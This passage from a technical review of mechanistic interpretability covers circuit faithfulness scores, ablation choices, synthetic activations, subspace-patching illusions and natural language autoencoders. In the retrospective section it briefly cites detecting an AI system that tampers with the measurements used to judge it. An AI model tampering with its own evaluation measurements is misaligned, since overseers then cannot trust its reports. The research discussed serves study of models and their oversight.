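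Variengien thought two changes probably explained the drop from 87 percent. Resampling does more damage than mean ablation here, and scrubbing tests individual paths between heads, whereas the original test kept or removed whole heads. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than it had seemed from the 87 percent result, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. The circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths to describe how the model does the task, but many other paths matter too, and nobody had a short description of them.

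The results also varied widely across examples, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first version and 64 in the second. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms inside the model. If so, the score averages over those mechanisms, and the circuit may explain the model's behavior well on some sentences and poorly on others.

### The score depends on the ablation

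The gap between 87 and 50 percent raises the question of how much of a score belongs to the circuit and how much to the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this directly. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. They then retested the IOI circuit while varying the method:

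- Replacing a component's output for one receiving component at a time gave substantially higher scores than replacing it for all of them.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating the circuit's heads at every token position except the ones the circuit specifies gave higher scores than ignoring positions.
- Averaging over more sentences when computing the mean activation raised the scores.
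- Sentences that name the giver first scored higher than sentences that name the recipient first.

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the fairest test replaces individual connections at specific positions. The median score on that test was well over 100 percent. A circuit that outperforms the whole model probably leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, which is also why the invented circuit above looked complete.

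The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. With the second, Miller and colleagues found much higher scores. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model barely preferred one name over the other. Scores for the middle half of the sentences, which excludes these outliers, still spanned up to 50 percentage points.

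The worst-case search by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, described earlier, found weaknesses in the IOI circuit. It also showed that a published circuit for completing Python documentation failed on some ordinary inputs.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one, using the example of a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program. For each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears irrelevant, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection appears essential. Earlier work had used the zero-ablation answer as the ground truth and reported that three automatic circuit-finding methods failed to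 recover it. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablation method to the ground truth, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The ablation helps define the task. Resampling among IOI sentences preserves everything those sentences have in common, including whatever leads the model to predict a name next. The resulting circuit explains how the model chooses between two names. Explaining why it outputs a name at all requires an ablation that removes the shared information. This is a good reason to report the ablation method with every score, but it doesn't justify all of the variation. The order of averaging, for example, has nothing to do with which task the circuit performs.

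To make judgments about circuits more systematic, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The tests cover three requirements: the circuit preserves the model's behavior, the behavior is localized in the circuit, and the circuit has no superfluous parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits that had been deliberately built into a network met the requirements, while those that researchers had found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A statistical test makes the threshold for passing explicit, but its result still depends on the ablation method.

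### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly changed either what they require a circuit to do or the network itself. OpenAI researchers changed the network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They used models whose weights are mostly zero and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks on Python code with everything else mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. One circuit picks the correct closing quotation mark. Its early neurons detect a quotation mark and classify it as single or double, and a later attention head copies that classification to the end of the string.

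A person can follow every step of a circuit like that, unlike the IOI circuit with its 26 heads. But the evidence comes from mean ablation, which was a much easier test for these circuits than resampling. It also comes from models trained to be readable, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have similarly clean explanations.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied Pythia-410M, an ordinary language model. They gave it long sequences of the symbols B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of B's rose from 50 to 150. They call this change the count effect, and they then searched for small sets of attention heads responsible for it.

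Their score combines two tests, because they regard removing an effect and reproducing it as separate requirements. If Δ is the original count effect,

removal = 1 − |Δ after zeroing the heads| / |Δ|,

recovery = 1 − |Δ − change produced by swapping the heads' outputs| / |Δ|.

The swap replaces the heads' outputs with their averages from the other count. Zeroing alone might just break the model. A swap might also succeed even if other components carry the same information.

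Li and colleagues chose sets of 1 to 12 heads separately for each of four ways of ordering the symbols. Removal ranged from 65.5 to 91.6 percent and recovery from 76 to 97 percent. For random sets of heads from the same layers, removal was 2 to 7 percent. The chosen sets also worked for other counts, but not reliably for other orderings. When they used eight heads chosen for one ordering on another, recovery ranged from −84 to 89 percent, where a negative value is worse than making no swap.

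Li and colleagues also tested whether heads found with these artificial sequences matter for ordinary language. In a new task, the model read sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and judged which of two states had more support. Zeroing eight heads chosen using only the symbol sequences lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. The prediction that these heads would matter therefore held on new inputs, but it is a much weaker claim than the ones Redwood tested. Because the rest of the model stays active, the result shows that the heads influence the answer, but Li and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the heads are sufficient without the rest of the model.

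Researchers still use the IOI task to compare automatic circuit-finding methods, now alongside arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They keep some of the test sentences private so that nobody can tune a circuit to them.

### The dispute over middling scores

Redwood's researchers disagreed about what their results meant, and some changed their minds. In the comment with the lower figures, Shlegeris wrote that a score of 95 percent would have made it tempting to call an explanation basically correct, but was unsure whether explanations with lower scores could help make AI systems safe. Shlegeris proposed using causal scrubbing to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Developers already do something similar with language models, training them to predict text but judging them largely by how good their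 answers are.

Shlegeris was more pessimistic in a later retrospective, also under Redwood Research's post. He still called causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but he described the project's main contribution as negative results, which had persuaded the team to abandon interpretability within months. He believed that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, so measuring faithfulness mattered little. "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations," he wrote. He argued that researchers who use a model's internals should instead show that doing so improves performance on practical problems, such as detecting when a system has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

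A co-author agreed that the metric was reasonable but said that others had used or built on the method. The results on small networks also make the record look better, since the revised induction hypothesis recovered 86 to 89 percent with fairly specific claims. Another reply noted that Shlegeris meant explanations that a person can fully understand. It might be more feasible to find a small set of components that does the task, without saying what each one computes.

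Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, welcomed causal scrubbing when it appeared but worried that it set too strict a standard for what counts as a real circuit. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discussed how strict the standard should be. One side argued that an explanation should recover about 99 percent of the gap in loss between a crude baseline and the model. Even a weak language model closes most of that gap, because so much of prediction is basic grammar and common phrases. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 8, a strong model 2.0, and a much weaker model 2.3. An explanation that brings the loss to 2.3 recovers 95 percent of the gap, but it may explain none of the abilities that only the strong model has. If those include dangerous abilities, the missing 5 percent matters most.

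The other side replied that models differ mainly in a few crucial places where one gets the answer right and the other doesn't, so an explanation could account for those places without reaching 99 percent overall. It also suspected that the test itself causes some of the missing performance, because resampling can insert misleading information or separate two heads that normally cancel each other out. The first side disagreed, because an explanation that overlooks such a cancellation is wrong about something important.

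In a comment on the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Rohin Shah, another researcher at Google DeepMind, observed that meaningfully sparse explanations don't reach 99 percent even for narrow behaviors. Nearly everything the field had produced by 2023 would therefore have failed a 99 percent standard. One example from the dialogue is the explanation of a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. A loose version recovered 77 percent of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 percent. Nanda's side considered this the best available account of what a component does across all text, but the other side didn't consider it complete.

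Each position seems defensible for a different kind of claim. To show that a head suppresses copying, it is enough that this accounts for much of its effect and that nobody can find important exceptions. But even 77 percent is a poor score for the claim that the head does nothing else, because the remaining 23 percent could come from any other behavior. Redwood's explanations were claims of the second kind, since causal scrubbing resamples whatever they leave out.

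Judging explanations by their usefulness avoids the choice of threshold, but to credit an explanation, one has to compare it with the best method that ignores the model's internals. The IOI explanation passed a test of usefulness. It implies that the circuit finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, so a sentence that repeats both names should confuse it. On such sentences the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. The researchers found these sentences after about an hour of thought, but admitted that they could have found them by trial and error without the circuit.

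The dialogue also proposes a test that would be harder to pass without real understanding. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, derive an explanation from the large model, and add it to the small one. If the small model then gets 80 percent of the way to the large model's performance, the explanation must contain much of what made the large model better. Capturing basic grammar wouldn't help an explanation pass, because the small model already has that.

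## Activations composed from hypothesized features

When a dataset has too few matching inputs for resampling, a researcher can add up the features that an explanation names and insert the sum instead. But the network may not process this sum as it processes its own activations. A correct explanation can then fail the test because the sample is off-distribution, or a wrong one can pass because the sample triggers unusual behavior in the network.

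### Adding up features

An SAE's encoder finds the strength of each feature in an activation a, and its decoder adds the features back up:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. To compose a synthetic activation, a researcher chooses the strengths and runs only the decoder.

The simplest assumption is that an activation is a bag of features, with no structure beyond which features are present and how strongly. If so, the network should respond to almost any sum of features with ordinary strengths as it does to its own activations. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after the first layer, at the last token of ten-token web texts. Their two main recipes for composing activations both start from the feature strengths of a real activation.

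The baseline recipe replaces each active feature with one of the ten features that activate about as often, and keeps the original strengths. The structured recipe is also meant to preserve the angles between features, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

1. Find the strongest feature in the real activation.
2. Take the 100 features that activate about as often, and pick the one whose cosine similarity to the strongest feature is closest to 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations.
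3. For each remaining active feature, measure its similarity to the old strongest feature and pick a replacement that is equally similar to the new one.
4. Keep all the strengths and run the decoder.

### Jumps and plateaus

To test whether GPT-2 responds to the composed activations as it does to real ones, Giglemiani and colleagues used two patterns from *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024). That paper starts from the idea that a network storing more features than it has dimensions will constantly get faint false readings of absent features, known as interference, so it should have some way of ignoring them.

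Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing a feature by less than 0.2 has no effect on the network's output. A push of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features then has no effect, because it changes each by only 0.1, while the same push along a single feature changes it by 1 and has an effect. Real activations should therefore lie on plateaus, where small pushes have no effect, and a push along a feature should leave the plateau sooner than a random push. Both predictions held in GPT-2 small, in tests that used the direction toward another real activation in place of a feature direction. Heimersheim cautioned that the plateaus might have a more trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on unfamiliar activations.

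Giglemiani and colleagues turned the second prediction into a sensitivity test. They took 1,000 real activations A and pushed each toward a target in 100 small steps:

A(n) = A + 0.5 · n · D,

where D is the direction from A to the target, scaled to length 1. After each step they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved. Typically it moved slowly at first and then jumped, so they recorded the step at which it rose most steeply. They did this for real targets, for both kinds of synthetic target, and for random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

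Each kind of target gives 1,000 recorded steps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between two such sets is the largest gap, at any step, between their shares of runs that have jumped by that step. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Target | Average step of the jump | KS distance from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured synthetic activation | 43.5 | 0.11 |
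| Baseline synthetic activation | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The structured activations came close to passing but did not match exactly, since two independent sets of 1,000 runs from the same distribution would differ by more than about 0.06 only one time in twenty.

The plateau test started from the synthetic activations instead. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed each kind of activation toward a random point and recorded how many steps it took for the final layer to move by 20 units. Real activations took the most steps. Structured activations took about as many as random points, and baseline activations took the fewest.

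The two tests can give different results because they examine different areas. In the sensitivity test, the jump toward a real activation came after a push of about 21 on average, while the targets were about 40 away. The test therefore mostly measures how far the activation can move before the network stops treating it as the original, and provides little information about the area around the target. The plateau test examines that area directly and is closer to a replacement test, in which the network processes the synthetic activation itself. A tester who ran only the sensitivity test might have concluded that the structured recipe produces nearly realistic samples.

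### What the sensitivity test measured

Even the near pass partly reflects how far away the targets are. With steps of fixed length, a more distant target tends to produce a later jump. Two activations of length r with cosine similarity c are r√(2(1 − c)) apart, which is 1.08r if c is 0.42 and 1.41r if c is 0. The structured recipe aims for the usual similarity between real activations, while the baseline recipe produces more distant targets.

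Giglemiani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each step covering 1 percent of the distance to the target. This gave KS distances of 0.22 for structured activations and 0.27 for baseline ones. Features chosen completely at random, which had scored 0.39 with fixed steps, now scored 0.19. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that both recipes still beat random features in this version, but in their table random features do better than both. Much of the structured recipe's advantage seems to have come from putting the target at the right distance.

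Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found another problem. Moving from A toward a target T also removes part of A:

A + α(T − A) = (1 − α)A + αT.

The output may change because the original information is disappearing, regardless of what T contains. Lee and Heimersheim instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated activations, T₁ − T₂, so that the direction did not depend on A. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, this reduced the effect on the output and nearly eliminated the difference between directions made from real activations and those made from random points. In a note later added to the 2024 report, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in its result about sensitive directions but did not withdraw its finding about plateaus, which the structured activations failed to reproduce.

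### Errors left by the autoencoder

A composed activation also has the flaws of the SAE that supplied its features. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions and found that this changed the model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size did. If an SAE's errors fall in especially damaging directions, a correct explanation written in its features could fail a test because of those errors alone.

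Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. When Lee and Heimersheim used errors of the same size along T₁ − T₂, the effect on predictions was generally closer to that of the SAE's errors. The two effects were nearly the same in layer 6 but differed considerably in other layers. SAE errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful for their size, but they still alter the model's predictions.

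SAE reconstruction errors are also far from random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, and larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. Averaging over more samples therefore won't remove these errors. A tester can estimate their effect by inserting plain reconstructions of real activations, then composed activations, and comparing the results. Giglemiani and colleagues ran this kind of check and found that reconstruction error contributed little to the difference between synthetic and real activations.

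Training an SAE to preserve the model's output instead of the activation doesn't solve the problem. Reconstructions from these end-to-end SAEs change the model's predictions less, but they tend to lie farther from the real activations, and the model may process them by a different path. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, the features of end-to-end SAEs also had no stronger effect on the output than those of ordinary SAEs.

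### Learning what real activations look like

Instead of writing rules for which features go together, researchers can train a model to generate realistic activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with a diffusion model, the kind of model that many image generators use. They collected one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model as it read web text. In training, they mixed each activation z with random noise ε:

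z(t) = (1 − t)z + tε,

where t runs from 0 (the real activation) to 1 (pure noise). The diffusion model sees z(t) and t and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation to the noise. Going the other way removes the noise.

In one dimension, suppose z is 3, ε is −1 and t is 0.5. The mixture is 1 and the direction is −4. Subtracting half the direction from the mixture gives 1 − 0.5 × (−4) = 3, the original value. In practice, many different activations could have produced the same mixture, so the model learns an average direction and has to remove the noise in many small steps. If it starts from pure noise, it generates a new activation.

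Nobody can judge an activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. For two sets with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is

FD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values mean greater similarity.

| Compared with real activations | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
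|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations from the best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The diffusion model did better than the SAE, although the SAE had the easier task of reconstructing real activations. For the larger Llama, however, the generated activations were much farther from real ones than two sets of real activations were from each other.

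The formula also uses only means and covariances. The random points in the GPT-2 experiment had the same mean and covariance as real activations, so their Fréchet distance would be close to zero, even though they lacked proper plateaus. A low Fréchet distance is therefore weak evidence that a network will process a sample normally.

In their other main check, Luo and colleagues mixed real activations with noise up to t = 0.5, removed the noise with the diffusion model, and inserted the results into the language model. This raised the 8-billion-parameter language model's loss by 0.051, while inserting SAE reconstructions raised it by 0.198. By this measure, the diffusion model preserves more of the information that later layers use.

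The same procedure can repair edited activations. Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, for example to make its output more positive or more concerned with a certain topic. Strong steering often garbles the text. In one example, a model steered toward scientific testing kept repeating a phrase about determining a method. Luo and colleagues added noise to the steered activations and then removed it. Across 500 SAE features, this improved the trade-off between fluency and how strongly the text expressed the intended concept, as graded by a language model. Some steering failures that look like evidence against a feature's description may therefore come from unrealistic activations.

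A tester could repair composed activations in this way, but the repair might change the property under test. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model correct more of an activation but also replace more of its content, so the tester would have to check that the repaired activation still contained the features named in the explanation. The model also generates activations of every kind, and Luo and colleagues did not build in a way to generate only those that fit a given explanation.

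A repaired activation may not lead to a realistic result either. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) applied the method to a model of protein sequences. One round of correction made a steered activation typical again, as measured by the diffusion model that had corrected it. But when they fed the proteins produced by 30 rounds of steering and rewriting back into the protein model, the resulting activations were no more typical than those from uncorrected steering. They attribute this to the rewriting procedure and how much of each protein it changed.

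### Why independent features make poor samples

Networks often arrange related concepts along curves, which partly explains the trouble with adding up features. For example, a concept's values might lie on a quarter circle of radius 1, described by two features with strengths cos θ and sin θ. Each strength can be anything from 0 to 1, but their squares have to add up to 1. Picking the strengths independently might give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center, or (0.1, 0.1), which is 0.14 from it. Both points have ordinary values for each feature, but neither is on the curve.

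Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Repeatedly swapping individual coordinates between real activations will eventually produce some combinations outside the region that real activations occupy, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range whatever the values of the others, as the bag-of-features assumption requires.

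Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. An SAE can represent a whole curve with a small group of features whose strengths change together along it, or with many local features that are each active over a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix the two approaches, dividing some stretches finely and covering others repeatedly. Turning up a single feature then pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features that activate together or avoid each other. Sampling the features in each group together should produce more realistic activations than matching features individually.

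Moving a model's activations off the curve can disrupt its answers. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about days of the week, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", its activations for the seven answers form a loop. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations from one day to another by two routes, each with 50 points. Along the loop, the model's preferred answer moved through the days in order. Along a straight line through the middle, the probability jumped between days that were not neighbors, and words other than days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

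The pattern was similar for months, letters and ages. Distance along the curve also predicted differences between the model's natural answers better than straight-line distance did. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distance along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distance. Curvature mattered less for weekdays, where the correlations were 0.99 and 0.89.

An activation between two real ones can give a partly correct answer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict the next number with about the right mean and spread. They then steered activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 toward those for a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Halfway along, the model's predictions had a mean of about 500, as intended, but were much too spread out. Steering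 along the curve that real activations follow between the two means kept the spread closer to 100. Comparing whole output distributions would have revealed the straight-line sample's error, which a test of average predictions alone would have missed.

### The right answer by an unused route

The unrealistic activations in these examples produced visibly strange outputs. Unrealistic activations can also produce exactly the predicted output, as in the failure mentioned earlier, where a swap activates an unused route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. The third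 carries x to the output.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation h that lies along v with the corresponding part of another activation h′:

h_new = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v.

The table shows four ways to run the network on 1 while patching from its run on 5.

| Patched part | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
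| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction passes the test perfectly, although neither of its units carries the signal in ordinary use. The disconnected unit takes different values on the two inputs, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the dormant unit, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that holds the position of the repeated name. They searched both the layer 8 MLP block, which the original circuit study had found to contribute little, and the layer 8 residual stream, which carries the position signal to the name movers. The score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100 percent, the model prefers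 the wrong name on average.

| Patched part | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Part of the direction that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Part of the direction that the next step ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

Replacing all of the MLP block's activations had almost no effect, and the slight effect was the opposite of the one expected. Replacing one direction within them removed nearly half of the model's preference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The MLP turns 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the internal dimensions have no effect on the output. In the residual stream, by contrast, the trained direction worked almost as well without the corresponding part, which suggests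 that it does encode the position.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who defend distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that removing the ignored part is an unreliable check, because it would also reject the third unit in the copying network. Part of that unit's direction lies among the combinations that the output ignores. When they removed this part and patched from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8.

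That figure depends on whether the direction is scaled back to length 1 after removing the ignored part shortens it. Wu and colleagues did not scale it, and they said that scaling would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, however, the third unit passes with scaling. The connected part of its direction is proportional to (0, 2, 1), and at length 1 it changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5. The mixed direction has the same connected part, so it passes too. Without scaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the third unit. With or without scaling, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about it.

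Wu and colleagues also objected that the evidence was weak. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, while GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the model's preference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer, because three such components together would change it.

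Wu and colleagues also interpreted the copying network differently, as computing x − x + x, with two copies of the input that normally cancel. Under this interpretation, the mixed direction holds a real copy, and the patch reveals it. This is another case where several explanations fit the same network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions. But they consider it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel exactly.

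The patching result is enough to show that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction. For the second claim, the result for the entire MLP is the most informative. A tester can run the same comparison with little extra work. If patching part of a component has a much larger effect than patching all of it, the component either contains signals that cancel or has a dormant route that the patch has switched on.

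### Harmless and harmful departures

Rejecting every off-distribution sample would not settle such cases. Patching only the third unit of the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, because the first and third units match on every input. That mismatch is harmless because the rest of the network doesn't use the first unit.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods shift activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. They call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the claim is about, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural activations. The same shift can be harmless for a claim about the output but harmful for a claim about an intermediate layer.

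Their example of a hidden pathway is a small network that reads four numbers (a, b, c, d) and computes

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5),

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5),

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d).

It answers "class A" if any of the three is above zero and "class B" otherwise. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
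|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes produce the predicted answer, but the first does so only through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation.

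As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the changed activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the answer goes back to B. They take this to confirm that the hidden pathway caused the change. But the point is the average of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so, as with the weekdays, a point between real activations need not be realistic.

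A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third possible answer, C, and a context value that makes C more likely. With natural activations, the network answers C only when the context value is above 1.25. After the first change in the table, that threshold drops to 0.75. Someone who tested only at 0.5 would see the expected answer and miss the problem.

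Grant and colleagues tried to reduce such departures by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended values. In an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In small synthetic tasks, maps whose patches stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on classes left out of training. The penalty doesn't rule out active hidden pathways, so Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts.

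## Activations rebuilt from written explanations

An SAE feature is only a direction with a strength. People read its label, which a language model usually writes based on texts that activate the feature. The composed activations described so far test the features but not their labels. A harder test is to rebuild the activation from written explanations alone and run the network on the result.

### Simulating features from their labels

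EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, studied this with Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. EleutherAI used another language model in place of the SAE encoder. That model read a short text and a feature's label, then predicted whether the feature would be active on the last token. In preliminary experiments, when the whole encoder was replaced, the model that received the rebuilt activations lost almost all of its performance.

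To find out what was going wrong, EleutherAI measured three parts of the job separately:

- Spotting active features: the simulator recognized about 40 percent of them. A larger simulator did little better, but telling the simulator how reliable each label had been in earlier tests raised this to 58 percent.
- Ruling out inactive features: it got about 90 percent right.
- Estimating strengths: its estimates had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real values.

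Being right about 90 percent of inactive features isn't accurate enough, because the SAE has about 131,000 features and only about 50 are active at a time. If the simulator wrongly activates 10 percent of the rest, it adds about 13,000 false features to some 20 correct ones. EleutherAI estimated that it would need to be right about at least 99.9 percent of inactive features, which would still leave about 130 wrongly activated. Counting only the simulator's most confident judgments didn't help, because it then missed nearly all the active features.

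The results were better when EleutherAI supplied the features' true strengths and left out features the simulator had wrongly identified as active. The correctly identified features could then be enough to produce coherent text, because the simulator was best at recognizing the strongest features, which matter most. But in this version, much of the information that the labels were supposed to provide comes from the real activation.

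The failure shows that the labels leave out much of what someone would need to reproduce the activation, but not that they are false. "Words about cooking" may be a fair label even if a reader can't tell from it whether the feature is active on "salt" in an article about icy roads.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

EleutherAI's labels came from a separate process that did not test whether activations could be rebuilt from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) made rebuilding the training goal. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs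 an activation.

If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training tries to minimize

L = E[ |h − R(V(h))|² ],

the average squared distance between an activation h and its reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the description doesn't have to convey how long the activation was. Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets that break off at a random point and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
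2. In the reinforcement learning stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor continues to learn from the new descriptions.

The warm start is necessary because nothing in L requires the text to be readable. In some early runs without it, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

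The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / E[ |h − h̄|² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and the reconstructions are off by 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

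The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, a reader's accuracy in classifying texts from the descriptions rose from 83 to 86 percent.

### A close reconstruction can still change behavior

FVE compares the reconstruction with h, whereas the tests in earlier sections compared how the rest of the network behaved when given each one. The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose an activation has two independent parts with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the smaller part. A reconstruction that reproduces the large part exactly and replaces the small one with its average has an FVE of 0.9 but loses everything later layers use. A reconstruction that reproduces the small part exactly and replaces the large one with its average has an FVE of 0.1 but leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

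The direct check would be to insert reconstructions from unedited descriptions into the model and measure how much its loss changes, as Luo and colleagues did with their diffusion model. The closest experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited descriptions.

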